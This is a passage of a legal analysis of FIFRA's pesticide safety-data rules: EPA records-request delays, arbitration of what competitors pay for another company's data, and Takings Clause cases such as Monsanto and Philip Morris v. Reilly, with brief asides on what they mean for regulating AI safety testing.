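The slowest request took 2,381 days. Headquarters processed 5,602 requests in the year and had 1,569 waiting at the end, almost exactly as many as at the start. EPA sorts requests by the volume and complexity of the records, so a request for a single study with a known number might go through quickly, while a request for every study on a chemical could take more than a year. A request that includes material a company claims as secret is likely to take longer still, and EPA advises people who want a faster answer to exclude it.

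Some of the recent delay came from problems with EPA's new online request system. EPA (2025) reported that people could not receive responses through the system until November 2023, and that most of its staff could not use it properly for over a month. Backlogs grew throughout that quarter.

Center for Food Safety's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) alleges that EPA is unlawfully withholding records about how it makes decisions on pesticide registrations. Those records may not be the safety data that section 10(d) makes public. But to judge a registration, people need to know how EPA interpreted the studies as well as what the studies found.

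Outsiders sometimes examine the companies' data. In *Neonicotinoid pesticides*, Sass, Donley and Freese (2024) assessed unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted to EPA on five neonicotinoids. The manufacturers' laboratories had given female rats one of three doses during pregnancy and while nursing, then tested their offspring for neurological effects. All three researchers work for environmental groups, so a manufacturer might doubt their interpretation. They describe their work as the first comprehensive assessment of these studies, even though neonicotinoids are widely used. The right to see a study does not ensure that anyone with the time and expertise will read it.

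The American files have also helped people check what companies told other governments. Researchers reported that a 2001 study showing harm from a form of the weedkiller glyphosate had never reached European Union regulators, and then looked for other cases. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* compares the studies of effects on the developing nervous system that companies had submitted to EPA with those they had disclosed in Europe. This comparison required knowing which studies EPA held.

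## How competitors pay for another company's safety data

Members of the public can read a pesticide study without paying the company that commissioned it, but a competitor that wants EPA to count the study towards its own registration usually has to wait, pay, or both. Section 3(c)(1)(F) of FIFRA sets the waiting periods and gives the two companies a way to settle the price, but it contains no rule for calculating it.

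### From exclusive use to free use

The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* keeps the periods that Congress set in 1978. For ten years after a new active ingredient is registered, the company that submitted the studies has exclusive use of them. Competitors can then cite the studies if they offer to pay, until fifteen years after submission, when citation becomes free.

The exclusive-use period runs from registration, but the right to compensation runs from submission, so a slow review shortens the time in which the company can collect payment. Suppose a company submits a cancer study in January 2026 and EPA registers the product in January 2028. Exclusive use lasts until January 2038 and the right to compensation until January 2041, which leaves three years in which competitors can cite the study if they pay for it.

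A 1996 amendment lets a company extend exclusive use by one year for every three minor uses it registers within the first seven years, up to a maximum of three extra years. Minor uses are mostly on crops grown on too small a scale to repay the cost of testing. EPA must also find that each use meets one of four conditions, such as a shortage of effective alternatives or a role in managing pests' resistance to other products. In the example, a full extension would last until January 2041, when the right to compensation also ends, so competitors would be unable to cite the study until then and could cite it free afterward.

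Much of the data a company submits gets less than the full ten years of exclusive use. If the company adds a new use during the ten years, the data supporting it are exclusive only for the time remaining, according to EPA's registration manual. When EPA requires further tests to keep an existing product on the market, competitors can cite the results, called defensive data, from the start if they offer to pay. Companies that already hold registrations for the same pesticide can also agree to produce defensive data together and share the cost.

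### The offer and the arbitrator

An applicant can use what EPA calls the cite-all method, relying on everything relevant in EPA's files and offering to pay every company with rights in the data. Or it can use the selective method, listing the tests its product requires and, for each one, submitting its own study, citing somebody else's, or showing that nobody has ever submitted one.

EPA tried to make everyone use cite-all, even applicants that had done all the required tests themselves. Courts struck this rule down in 1982 because EPA had skipped the required public consultation, and again in 1983 because the Act gave applicants a choice, according to Coil (1986), *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*, an article in a Columbia University law journal. EPA did not have lasting regulations until August 1984, almost six years after Congress passed the scheme.

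A competitor's offer to pay need not name a sum. EPA's form has a box for a general offer to pay whatever section 3(c)(1)(F) requires. If the companies have not agreed on a price or a way to set one within 90 days after the offer is delivered, either can request binding arbitration. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, a government agency best known for settling labour disputes, then appoints an arbitrator. The companies split the arbitrator's fee equally.

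EPA may not hold up the registration while they argue, so a newcomer can be selling its product before anyone knows what it owes for the data. The Act gives both companies a reason to see the process through:

- If the company that submitted the data refuses to negotiate or arbitrate, or does not comply with the result, it forfeits compensation for that application.
- If the newcomer does any of these things, EPA must deny its application or cancel its registration without a further hearing.

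Each company has 15 days to respond before EPA acts. The newcomer risks more, since it could lose its product, while the other company could lose only one payment. EPA can threaten this because it controls the licence, but an AI regulator might not have that power.

The arbitrator's decision is final. Courts may review it only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct, and a company alleging any of these must provide sworn statements about specific instances.

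### A share of the cost or the value of a head start

Manufacturers and their competitors disagreed about what the arbitrators should include in the payment. Competitors wanted to pay a share of what the tests had cost. The large manufacturers also wanted to be paid for the time competitors saved, because a company that cites existing studies can start selling years earlier than one that has to produce its own.

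The manufacturers reasonably argued that a competitor who paid a share of the cost of testing one successful chemical paid nothing towards the thousands that a company screens and rejects to find it. Their trade association told Congress that competitors should not immediately benefit from research when they had "no obligations to support the failures".

Coil sides with the competitors. He argues that if a newcomer has to pay for the time it saves as well as for the tests, it pays about as much as it would have lost by repeating the tests itself. That would have much the same effect as exclusive use, which Congress had refused to grant for most of the data then in dispute. The Department of Justice had warned in 1977 that compensation could become a way of "pricing data out of reach of small competing manufacturers".

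EPA had to choose between these views in older disputes still governed by the 1972 Act. In EPA's *Ciba-Geigy Industries v. Farmland Industries* (1980), an administrative law judge, who hears cases within the agency, ruled that a newcomer owed only a share of the actual cost of producing the data. According to Coil, the judge rejected a royalty-like payment that would have covered the value of the time saved. The head of EPA affirmed the decision in July 1981, and the same judge ruled the same way in another case a year later.

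The first arbitrators appointed under the 1978 Act reached the opposite conclusion. Stauffer Chemical patented butylate, a weedkiller used on corn, in 1959 and registered it in 1968. The patent expired in 1976. PPG Industries, another large chemical company, later applied to register butylate it made itself and cited Stauffer's data, but the two companies could not agree on a price for the data.

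In June 1983, after months of testimony, the arbitrators put the cost of the relevant data at $2.93 million in 1983 dollars. They excluded duplicate tests, as well as data that Stauffer had submitted only before 1970. They ordered PPG to pay half, $1,465,000, and did not discuss any other way to divide the cost.

The arbitrators then added a royalty of 15 cents, adjusted for inflation, on each pound of butylate PPG sold from 1983 to 1992. They reasoned that PPG had reached the market about five years sooner than it could have without Stauffer's data. They also held PPG's "slavish" copying of Stauffer's product labels against it, though they acknowledged that Stauffer had not copyrighted the labels. From 1988, the royalty applied each year to no more pounds than PPG's highest annual sales from 1983 to 1987.

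PPG was expected to sell 47.25 million pounds in the first five years. From this, Coil estimated that the royalty would come to about $14 million over ten years, nearly ten times the payment for the tests. He called the royalty a windfall and suspected that PPG's size and the copied labels had influenced the arbitrators, although copying the labels was legal and Congress had not made compensation depend on the payer's size.

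### Both companies go to court

PPG thought the award was much too high. Stauffer claimed that it was about $50 million too low.

Stauffer was already one of 13 large companies challenging the whole arrangement. Article III of the Constitution gives the judicial power of the United States to courts whose judges serve for life and are protected from pay cuts by Congress. The companies argued that those judges should decide what one business owed another, and that Congress had instead given the decision to private arbitrators, whose rulings the judges could hardly review. They won in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *Union Carbide Agr. Products Co. v. Ruckleshaus* (1983). The court blocked the entire system of data use and compensation, though it could have struck down only the limit on judicial review.

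The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Company* (1985). Justice O'Connor wrote that the right to compensation came from FIFRA rather than from state law. An earlier decision had stopped Congress from moving an ordinary state-law contract claim out of the courts. But Congress had created the right to compensation as part of a programme to protect public health, so it had more freedom to decide who would resolve disputes over it.

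The companies also argued that a judge had to decide disputes between private businesses because the government was not a party. O'Connor thought this put form above substance. Congress could have let EPA charge newcomers a fee for using data, and it could have subsidised the companies that produced the data. Neither measure would have required a judge to value the data. The Act combined the two steps by having newcomers pay the producers directly, with an arbitrator available if they disagreed.

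She also noted that newcomers consented to arbitration when they offered to pay, and that EPA could punish noncompliance without going to court. Judges could still deal with fraud, misconduct and constitutional errors. A year earlier, in the Monsanto case, the Court had held that letting competitors use data submitted after the 1978 Act did not take the original company's property. Together, the two decisions removed most of the constitutional doubt about the scheme.

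O'Connor left open whether a company could go to court to enforce an award, and whether Congress had unlawfully handed over its lawmaking power by giving arbitrators no standard for setting the price. She observed that the Act's history was "far from silent" about compensation, which encouraged those who thought Congress had meant newcomers to pay only a share of the cost.

In *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1986), PPG asked Judge Harris to set aside the arbitrators' award, arguing that they had committed misconduct by applying the wrong standard. Harris found that there was no standard for them to apply. The 1972 Act had required "reasonable compensation for producing the test data", but in 1978 Congress removed both the word "reasonable" and the reference to producing the data.

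The Act's history also helped explain the change. An EPA official had told Congress that the agency hired a consultant to help it find a formula, and the consultant recommended against having one. EPA then proposed some factors to consider but withdrew them after many objections. "We frankly don't know how to do it," the official said. Harris concluded that Congress had deliberately left the choice to arbitrators, case by case. He also held that the delegation was lawful because the arbitrators were disinterested and did not belong to the industry they were regulating.

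The award therefore survived PPG's challenge to how the arbitrators set the price. PPG had also accused Stauffer of fraud or misrepresentation in its evidence to the arbitrators, but Harris did not decide those claims in this ruling.

Coil had better evidence for what legislators expected than for what they enacted. A 1972 Senate report referred to sharing the cost of producing the data, and in 1977 Senator Leahy, who managed the Senate bill, spoke of a developer's right to recover "data generation costs". But Congress then removed the words that tied compensation to those costs. Harris's reading fits the final text better, though it gives newcomers very little idea of what they will have to pay.

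### Dividing the bill

Even when companies agree to share only the cost of testing, they can disagree about the shares. In January 1985 the arbitrators in *FMC Corp. v. Tricon International* considered defensive data for the pesticide ethion. The Act expressly refers to sharing the cost of developing defensive data. FMC wanted to split the cost equally, and Tricon wanted to split it by market share. Coil reports that the arbitrators adopted neither proposal, because they thought both were only opening positions in a negotiation and that two willing companies with very different sales would probably settle on something else.

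They did give the companies some guidance. The cost should include interest and inflation. If market share mattered, it should be each company's expected future share, because past sales could be misleading when companies could transfer their registrations. Sales abroad should also count in countries where an American registration satisfied the local rules. The companies then reached a settlement.

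A later dispute involved much more money. Griffin applied in 1996 to register products containing the insecticide malathion, citing up to 118 studies that Cheminova had submitted. Griffin received its registrations in 1998 and began selling the products, but the companies could not agree on compensation. The arbitration took about 18 months and included 11 days of hearings and testimony from 16 witnesses.

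Griffin asked to pay less because it had a smaller market share. It added that a fire at a supplier's plant in Mexico had reduced its ability to make malathion products. Cheminova replied that Griffin was good at marketing and could expand, and that its current share did not matter because it had an equal opportunity to compete. In June 2001 the arbitrators ordered Griffin to pay $13,264,090 plus interest. They adjusted the original cost of the studies for inflation and divided it almost equally, because they thought each company's opportunity in the market was a better basis than its actual sales.

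Griffin did not pay the award. It argued that a court could not order payment because the Act's only penalty for ignoring an award was to cancel the registration. Judge Huvelle rejected this argument in *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002), which settled, at least in her court, one of the questions O'Connor had left open. Congress had made the arbitration "binding", which normally means that courts will enforce the result. Cancellation would also have come more than three years after Griffin started selling malathion, and it would not have paid Cheminova anything.

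Huvelle's opinion gives the award as $13,264,090, but the attached judgment orders Griffin to pay $13,624,090. Someone seems to have swapped two digits, which would have cost Griffin an extra $360,000 if nobody corrected it.

Other companies have agreed to split data costs by market share. *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs*, an article by the law firm Taft, describes how Drexel cited data on the weedkiller atrazine from a company that later became part of Syngenta. After arbitration, Drexel and Syngenta split the cost of the data according to their shares of the atrazine market and agreed to split future costs the same way.

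Albaugh, another distributor, could not agree on a price with Syngenta, so it arranged to sell atrazine under Drexel's registration and pay half of any future payments Drexel made to Syngenta. In the early 2000s, Syngenta submitted 190 new studies during an EPA review. Drexel heard that Albaugh might leave the business, so it asked Syngenta for a bill of $1.5 million, paid it at once and charged Albaugh half. Albaugh ended the contract. Drexel later made three more payments to Syngenta, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Albaugh did not have to contribute to those.

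Disputes over smaller sums can also end up in court. During another arbitration over data compensation, the Non-Dietary Exposure Task Force negotiated a $500,000 settlement with Tagros, an Indian manufacturer, which then refused to sign it. The task force obtained an award from the arbitrator, and when Tagros still did not pay, a federal court confirmed the award in June 2015, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *U.S. District Court Affirms FIFRA Arbitration Award*.

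### The same studies at three prices

The payment depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. In this example, only one newcomer cites Stauffer's $2.93 million of studies. Farmers buy 37.8 million pounds of the weedkiller a year, and sales stay level for ten years. A large newcomer expects a quarter of the market, or 9.45 million pounds a year, which matches the average in the forecast for PPG. A small newcomer expects 2.5 percent, or 945,000 pounds a year. The Stauffer formula is half the testing cost plus 15 cents a pound. The figures exclude interest and future inflation.

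| Method | Large newcomer pays | Small newcomer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $1,465,000 (1.6 cents a pound) | $1,465,000 (15.5 cents a pound) |
| Market share | $732,500 (0.8 cents a pound) | $73,250 (0.8 cents a pound) |
| Stauffer formula | $15,640,000 (16.6 cents a pound) | $2,882,500 (30.5 cents a pound) |

The large newcomer would pay about 21 times as much under the Stauffer formula as under market share, and more than five times what all the tests cost. The small newcomer would pay nearly the full cost of the tests under the same formula, so citing them would save it several years but hardly any money.

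If the companies split the cost equally, the small newcomer would have to recover ten times as much on each pound it sells as its larger rival. Dividing the cost by market share removes that disadvantage, but Stauffer would then bear 97.5 percent of the cost of data that a competitor was also using. This method also requires a forecast of market share, and a newcomer has a strong incentive to underestimate its own.

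The results would change again if more companies cited the studies. With two newcomers, an equal share would fall from a half to a third, and the first newcomer might want a partial refund. The 1972 Senate report expected EPA to reallocate costs as new applicants arrived, but the current Act leaves this to the companies and their arbitrators.

### How well the scheme works

Under the arrangement, a dispute about data could no longer keep a product off the market, which had been the worst feature of the 1972 law. By 1985 EPA had issued many registrations to companies that cited other companies' studies. The disputes can still take years. Griffin had been selling malathion for about three years when the arbitrators set its payment. Meanwhile, Cheminova waited for its money and Griffin had to set its prices without knowing one of its main costs.

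Exclusive use keeps competitors waiting much longer, up to 13 years in the United States and 15 in Canada. The Canadian Pest Control Products Regulations also start with ten years for a new active ingredient, but let a company add up to five by registering minor uses. As in the United States, competitors must pay to use some other data, and binding arbitration settles the amount if the companies cannot agree. Senator Leahy argued that the American period would do little extra harm to competition, since it applied largely to chemicals that companies could patent anyway and was generally shorter than a patent. Coil points out, however, that a pesticide can take so long to develop that its patent gives little protection once it is on sale.

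Arbitration can also be expensive. Stauffer's case produced 2,700 pages of transcript for studies that had cost less than $3 million. Companies may accept this expense when $13 million is at stake, but for a few cheap studies, the lawyers and expert witnesses could easily cost more than the data. A small company might then accept a high price for the data to avoid a hearing.

A newcomer would also find it hard to tell whether the price was high. Section 3(c)(1)(F) does not require anyone to publish an award, and EPA stays out of the disputes. Many of the known figures became public only because one of the companies sued. A newcomer therefore has few past awards to consult, while a large manufacturer that has been through several arbitrations knows what it received. Publishing the awards would let both companies see what others had paid for similar studies, though it would not give arbitrators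 a common standard.

The effect on generic producers is harder to judge. Coil's claim that payments for early entry rebuild the barriers Congress tried to remove is an argument about incentives, not a measurement. PPG and Griffin did enter their markets, but neither was the kind of small business Congress had hoped to help. PPG was among the hundred largest industrial companies in the country, and the chemical company DuPont owned 51 percent of Griffin. Albaugh found a way to sell atrazine without its own agreement with Syngenta, but it needed a competitor's registration. None of these cases include companies that decided not to apply because of the possible cost.

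## When disclosure counts as taking property

FIFRA usually lets a pesticide company claim payment when a competitor cites its studies, but not when EPA sends them to a toxicologist. If the studies are the company's property, the Takings Clause might require the government to pay for releasing them. The Supreme Court has ruled on such a claim only once, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.*, and its decision depended on when the company had submitted each study.

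### Monsanto's lawsuit

Monsanto asked a federal court in Missouri to stop EPA from using or disclosing the company's data under the 1978 Act. According to *Data Use and Compensation Under FIFRA* (Safir and Reagan, 1984), courts in three federal circuits had already rejected other companies' argument that letting competitors use their data was a taking, though the courts gave different reasons.

The Missouri court disagreed with them in April 1983. It held that the rules on data use gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense". It also held that publication would destroy the data's value and do the public little good, since EPA's decision to register a product and approve its label was all the assurance anybody needed. The court declared the rules on use and disclosure unconstitutional and permanently barred EPA from enforcing them.

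The government appealed, arguing in the Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Appellant* that Monsanto had produced the data to sell pesticides, which it could still do. Without FIFRA, any competitor could have copied an unpatented Monsanto pesticide without testing it, so the Act had given Monsanto more protection from competition. The government also relied on *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which the Supreme Court let it ban the sale of eagle feathers without compensating the owners, even though selling the feathers was the most profitable use of them. FIFRA left Monsanto's most profitable business alone and required only that the public could see the safety data.

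### What made the data property

The Supreme Court decided the case in June 1984. Justice Blackmun, who wrote the opinion, first considered whether Monsanto owned anything that the government could take. The Constitution protects property but does not create it, so he looked to state law. Missouri law treated trade secrets as property and defined them as the *Restatement* does. Blackmun also noted that people can sell a trade secret, put it in a trust or lose it in bankruptcy, as they can with other property. The Court held that the Takings Clause protected Monsanto's data to the extent that Missouri law did.

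EPA argued that FIFRA, as a federal statute, overrode any property rights that Missouri had created. Blackmun replied that if Congress could cancel state property rights in this way, the Takings Clause would have "lost all vitality".

The owner of a trade secret gives up the right to it by revealing the secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Blackmun therefore thought it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use published studies to develop products, advertise them or register them abroad. The secret was valuable because it gave Monsanto an advantage over competitors, and publication would end that advantage.

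In a footnote, he used the same reasoning to conclude that profits lost because disclosure revealed a pesticide's harmful side effects "cannot constitute the taking of a trade secret". The company would lose that money because customers valued the product less, not because competitors had learned its secrets. On this reasoning, an AI developer could not demand compensation for customers who left after reading that its model had failed a safety test. It could claim only for the advantage it lost to rivals, who would probably learn more from a detailed test method than from a bad result.

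### What Monsanto could expect

Governments reduce the value of property all the time without taking it. To tell the difference, courts usually weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978):

- the economic effect on the owner;
- interference with the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations;
- the character of the government's action.

The Supreme Court found Monsanto's expectations strong enough to decide the case without the other factors. The company's reasonable expectations depended on the law in force when it submitted the data.

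From October 1978, the law allowed EPA to publish safety data and, after a time, to let competitors cite them. Monsanto could not submit a study on those terms and then claim that it had expected secrecy, so disclosing the study was not a taking. Monsanto objected that this was an unconstitutional condition, one that made it give up a constitutional right in return for a government benefit. Blackmun answered that the government could plainly regulate the sale of pesticides, which had long worried the public, and that Monsanto had kept submitting data after 1978. A company that submitted data "in exchange for the economic advantages of a registration" had no claim if it knew the conditions and they were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. If it valued its secrets more than its American sales, it could sell the product only abroad.

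Before 22 October 1972, FIFRA neither allowed nor forbade EPA to disclose safety data, and the Court found no taking for this period either. The Trade Secrets Act banned unauthorised disclosure, but Blackmun did not consider this a promise that Congress would never authorise it. The industry already attracted so much concern and regulation that there was a substantial possibility Congress would decide to make the data public. There was also some evidence that companies knew officials used one applicant's data to assess another's product.

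Between those dates, Monsanto could reasonably rely on the 1972 Act's explicit guarantee for data it marked as trade secrets. Disclosing a study from these six years would be a taking if the study was a trade secret under Missouri law, Monsanto had marked it as one, and disclosure broke that guarantee. EPA's use of the study for a competitor's application would be a taking only if arbitration failed to make up for the lost market value.

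The date of submission mattered more than the date of the research. On the Court's reasoning, a study that Monsanto finished in 1977 but submitted in 1979 would have had no protection. A study submitted in 1971 would also have had none. Congress amended the Act in 1975 to extend its safeguards back to 1970, but Monsanto could not have known in 1971 that Congress would do this.

Justice O'Connor disagreed about studies submitted before 1972. She thought publishing them would be a taking, because the law had forbidden officials to publish them, the government had not made a practice of it, and no applicant had expected it. Officials could be criminally punished for disclosure under the Trade Secrets Act, while the 1972 Act set no penalty unless they intended to defraud. She could not see why applicants could expect secrecy under the weaker law but not under the stronger one. If heavy regulation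 made that expectation unreasonable before 1972, she argued, it should have done so afterward as well. She wanted the Missouri court to find out more about what Monsanto had expected before deciding on the use of the older data within EPA.

Justice O'Connor's argument about disclosure is persuasive, particularly since the Department of Agriculture had closed its files to outsiders in 1949. But the majority required an express promise of confidentiality, and officials' long habit of keeping the data confidential did not meet that requirement.

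### Payment instead of an injunction

The Supreme Court set aside the Missouri court's order even though some disclosures might be takings. The Constitution lets the government take property for public use if it pays, even if it pays later. A court should not block a lawful taking when the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. Monsanto could do that under the Tucker Act, which allows constitutional claims for money against the United States.

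Monsanto also argued that the rules on data use took its property for the private benefit of its competitors. Blackmun held that Congress had a public purpose, which was to avoid duplicate research and increase competition. He also rejected the Missouri court's view that product labels gave the public enough information. He wrote that Congress could decide how much people should know, and that readers of the studies could check EPA's decisions and look for risks specific to their own use of a product.

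If EPA used Monsanto's data for a competitor's application, Monsanto had to go through arbitration before it could ask the government to cover any shortfall in compensation. No arbitration had yet taken place, so the Court put off deciding whether the arbitration scheme was constitutional. A company seeking compensation for disclosure to the public would sue the government directly, and taxpayers would pay any compensation awarded.

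The Court upheld FIFRA's arbitration system for valuing trade secrets a year after this case, in Union Carbide, and a separate agency, not EPA, appoints the arbitrators. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, mistakenly writes that the Court approved the system in this case and that EPA oversees it. The arbitrators' awards cover use by competitors but not disclosure to the public, so an AI statute that copied the system would leave a developer's claim over public disclosure unresolved.

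The Court left all of FIFRA in force. In its last footnote, it emphasised that EPA could still disclose everything the Act allowed, though it might owe compensation for one limited class of data. That class stopped growing in 1978, when Congress withdrew the promise of secrecy.

### The total-loss rule

The Supreme Court finds some takings without weighing the *Penn Central* factors. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), it held that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her accept a cable box on her roof. A permanent physical occupation is a taking however small the owner's loss or great the public benefit. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a regulation is also a taking if it leaves land with no economically beneficial use. Musser calls this the total wipeout rule.

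Publication always ends a trade secret. If the total wipeout rule covered secrets, every law that made a company publish one would be a taking, and courts could not weigh the benefit to public health against the company's loss. This is hard to reconcile with the *Monsanto* decision. Publishing a study from 1971, 1975 or 1980 would have ended its secrecy completely, but the Court found a possible taking only for the study from 1975. However, *Monsanto* came eight years before *Lucas*, and the Court has not heard another case about the taking of a trade secret.

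### The cigarette ingredients case

A federal appeals court had to choose between these approaches when Massachusetts tried to publish what was in cigarettes. A 1996 state law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients added to each brand, from the largest amount to the smallest. The health department would publish any of this if it found a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that doing so "could reduce risks to public health", unless the state's attorney general advised that publication would be an unconstitutional taking. A company had 60 days' notice before publication, in which it could sue, change the recipe or withdraw the brand from Massachusetts.

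The companies sued before submitting any lists. They had spent millions of dollars developing their recipes and had failed to copy one another's by chemical analysis. Massachusetts did not dispute that an ordered list of ingredients would make copying much easier. The trial court ruled for the companies in 2000, but an appeals panel reversed by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling, reheard the case and decided for the companies, also by two to one. Judge Torruella wrote the lead opinion in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). Judge Selya agreed with the result but not with most of the reasoning, and Judge Lipez dissented.

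Torruella declined to apply the total-loss rule, because *Lucas* concerned land and the Supreme Court had warned in that case that regulation could make personal property worthless without counting as a taking. He instead worked through all three *Penn Central* factors. He found that the companies had at least some reasonable expectation of keeping their recipes secret and that the economic effect could be enormous, since a brand such as Marlboro was worth billions of dollars. Those two factors might not have been enough, but the character of the law decided the matter for him, because it destroyed the secrets entirely if publication merely "could" help public health.

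Torruella also doubted that full lists would help much, because people might overlook dangerous ingredients in the middle. Minnesota told the public when products contained particular substances, such as arsenic or formaldehyde. Texas collected full lists but kept trade secrets confidential. The companies complied with both laws without complaint, and no evidence suggested that a similar approach would fail in Massachusetts. Torruella said he was not requiring the state to choose the narrowest possible law, but he plainly thought a better-targeted one would be easier to defend.

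Selya thought Torruella had made the case too complicated. He relied mainly on the Monsanto decision, which he read to mean that once the owner of a secret has a reasonable expectation of keeping it, disclosure without payment is a taking, and courts need not weigh the public interest. State trade secret law gave the companies that expectation until they handed the lists over. As an additional argument, he saw no principled reason to confine automatic takings to land. Land and secrets both get their value from the owner's right to keep others out, which is why ten acres in Manhattan cost more than ten similar acres in rural Maine.

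The difference matters for any law that requires disclosure of safety data. Under Torruella's approach, a state could defend its law by showing that the information greatly benefits public health and that a narrower disclosure would benefit it less. Under Selya's approach, the state would still have to pay compensation even if it showed this.

Lipez accepted much of Torruella's reasoning but thought it supported the opposite result. The companies had challenged the whole law before the state published anything, so they had to show more than that the state might sometimes misuse it. Massachusetts could have named only the harmful ingredients in each brand, which would have harmed the companies far less and still warned smokers. The state's rules also kept the lists confidential while a company challenged a proposed disclosure. Lipez agreed that publishing complete lists would almost certainly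 be a taking, but he would have waited until the state tried to do so.

### How the court distinguished Monsanto

Massachusetts argued that it was doing what the Supreme Court had allowed EPA to do after 1978. Torruella disagreed for two main reasons. First, Monsanto was complaining about data it had already submitted, with notice of what EPA could do with them, while the tobacco companies were trying to avoid submitting anything. Second, in return for its data, FIFRA gave Monsanto a registration, a period of exclusive use and a system for charging competitors, while Massachusetts offered the tobacco companies only the chance to go on selling a legal product.

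The argument about timing is the weaker of the two. The Monsanto decision also covered studies the company would submit in future, and Torruella acknowledged that the timing problem did not affect that part of the case. If timing were all that mattered, a pesticide company could get round the decision by suing before it submitted its next study. The difference in benefits therefore has to be the main argument.

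Torruella relied on a footnote in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), in which the Supreme Court called a pesticide registration a "valuable Government benefit" but refused to say the same of permission to build on one's own land. He thought selling cigarettes was more like building on land. Selya agreed that the law imposed an unconstitutional condition, because the companies had to give up their secrets or leave a lucrative market.

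Monsanto faced a similar choice on a larger scale, between disclosing its studies and giving up sales of new pesticides in the United States. The two cases differed because Congress had made pesticides a licensed business and given registrants some protection from competitors in return.

The companies also got an injunction, which the Supreme Court had denied Monsanto. Torruella noted that courts do not normally issue one when the owner can sue for compensation, but Massachusetts had waived this objection by not raising it. Musser says that the court struck down the law because it had no mechanism for compensation. That overstates how firm a rule the decision set about remedies. A state that did raise the objection might have to pay for its disclosures without having to stop them.

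### Raisins and union organisers

The Supreme Court returned to the idea of a government benefit in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To keep raisin prices stable, a government committee could make growers hand over part of their crop without payment. It demanded 47 percent in 2002–2003 and 30 percent the following year. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $480,000 for the missing raisins and about $200,000 more for disobeying the order.

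The Supreme Court held that the demand was a physical taking of property. The government had relied heavily on the Monsanto decision, arguing that growers chose to enter the raisin market and could plant different crops or sell their grapes for wine. Chief Justice Roberts answered that selling produce was a basic and familiar use of property, unlike a permit to sell hazardous chemicals. According to *Takings Clause*, a summary of the case, he wrote that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack," and that the government could not hold the ability to sell produce "hostage".

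Eight of the nine justices joined this part of the opinion. It limited the Monsanto decision without overruling it, because Roberts still treated permission to sell a dangerous chemical as something the government could exchange for a company's rights. The scope of that limit is less clear. The government had taken actual raisins and acquired title to them, and Roberts distinguished such appropriations from regulations that restrict what owners may do. He answered yes to the question about conditions on commerce, but qualified the answer with "at least in this case". A law that makes a company publish a test result does not physically take anything, but it does end the company's power to keep the information from others. Roberts also quoted an old decision that the government could not appropriate a patented invention without payment, so he did not confine the principle to physical property.

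*Horne* also made it easier to resist a government demand for property. The family could refuse to hand over the raisins and raise the taking as a defence against the fine, without first paying it and then suing for compensation under the Tucker Act.

Six years later, the Court considered a California rule that let union organisers visit farms to talk to workers. In June 2021 it held, by six votes to three, that the rule was automatically a physical taking (SCOTUSblog, *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*). *Well, you really can say keep out in California* (2021), a post welcoming the decision, quotes Roberts's statement that government-authorised invasions, "whether by plane, boat, cable, or beachcomber", require compensation. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that a temporary limit on the right to exclude others should not automatically be a taking. In *Property owners win big in Cedar Point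 Nursery v. Hassid*, published the day of the ruling, Slaughter warned that the decision called into question many regulations that protect workers and the public.

*Cedar Point* concerned people walking onto land. But the right to exclude others is also central to a trade secret, and a company could argue that a disclosure law takes away that right by giving everyone access. However, Howe (2021), in *Court holds that regulation guaranteeing union access to employees is unconstitutional*, reports that Roberts made an exception for inspections the government requires as a condition of permits and licences. The ruling may therefore strengthen a company's objection to disclosure in general without undermining the kind of bargain that FIFRA makes.

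### Can disclosure be the price of selling?

Kapczynski (2022), in *The Public History of Trade Secrets*, argues that legislatures should not need a licensing scheme to justify disclosure. She proposes that governments be allowed to require companies to reveal secrets as a condition of taking part in a market, whenever the information helps show the nature of a product or service. Her examples include secret data about the risks and benefits of consumer products.

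Kapczynski argues from history that trade secret law once dealt mainly with fair competition and commercial morality, and that courts in the laissez-faire era rejected secrecy claims that conflicted with the public's right to know. In her account, lawyers and judges only later came to treat secrets as intellectual property protected by the Constitution. Her account fits Justice Holmes's 1917 remark that a trade secret dispute starts from the duty of someone who has accepted a confidence, not from property. EPA relied on this remark in the Monsanto case, but Blackmun answered that Holmes had not denied that trade secrets were property.

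*Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), one of the old labelling cases that helped defeat Mobay in 1981, gives more support to the idea of a market condition. Its rule that a state may insist on "fair information" for buyers does not depend on a licence. Blackmun cited the case when he explained why Monsanto had no claim to secrecy after 1978. Torruella read it more narrowly. He thought "fair information" might mean less than a complete recipe, and the syrup maker in that case had already printed its ingredients on the label. The dispute was about adding the word "compound" and the place of manufacture, so the Court had not needed to think hard about a genuine secret.

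The main objection to Kapczynski's proposal comes from the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. Torruella quotes the rule that the government may not make people give up a constitutional right, including the right to compensation, in exchange for a discretionary benefit that has "little or no relationship to the property". If permission to sell counted as a benefit, the government could attach almost any demand to it, and the Takings Clause would rarely protect a business. Roberts had the same worry about the raisin growers.

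Musser reports a dispute over whether the objection extends to licensed industries. Some scholars think the government cannot make a company forfeit property rights to get a licence, while others think the company has no takings claim if the law never promised secrecy. The Monsanto decision favours the second view, because the Court rejected Monsanto's objection to the condition. But the Court required only a rational relation between the condition and a legitimate interest. When government makes landowners give up land for a building permit, it must meet a stricter test of "rough proportionality" between means and ends. The tobacco companies asked for that test, and Torruella refused because the Supreme Court had applied it only to land. If a later court extended it to trade secrets, even a licensing agency would have to show that the amount it published was proportionate to the risk.

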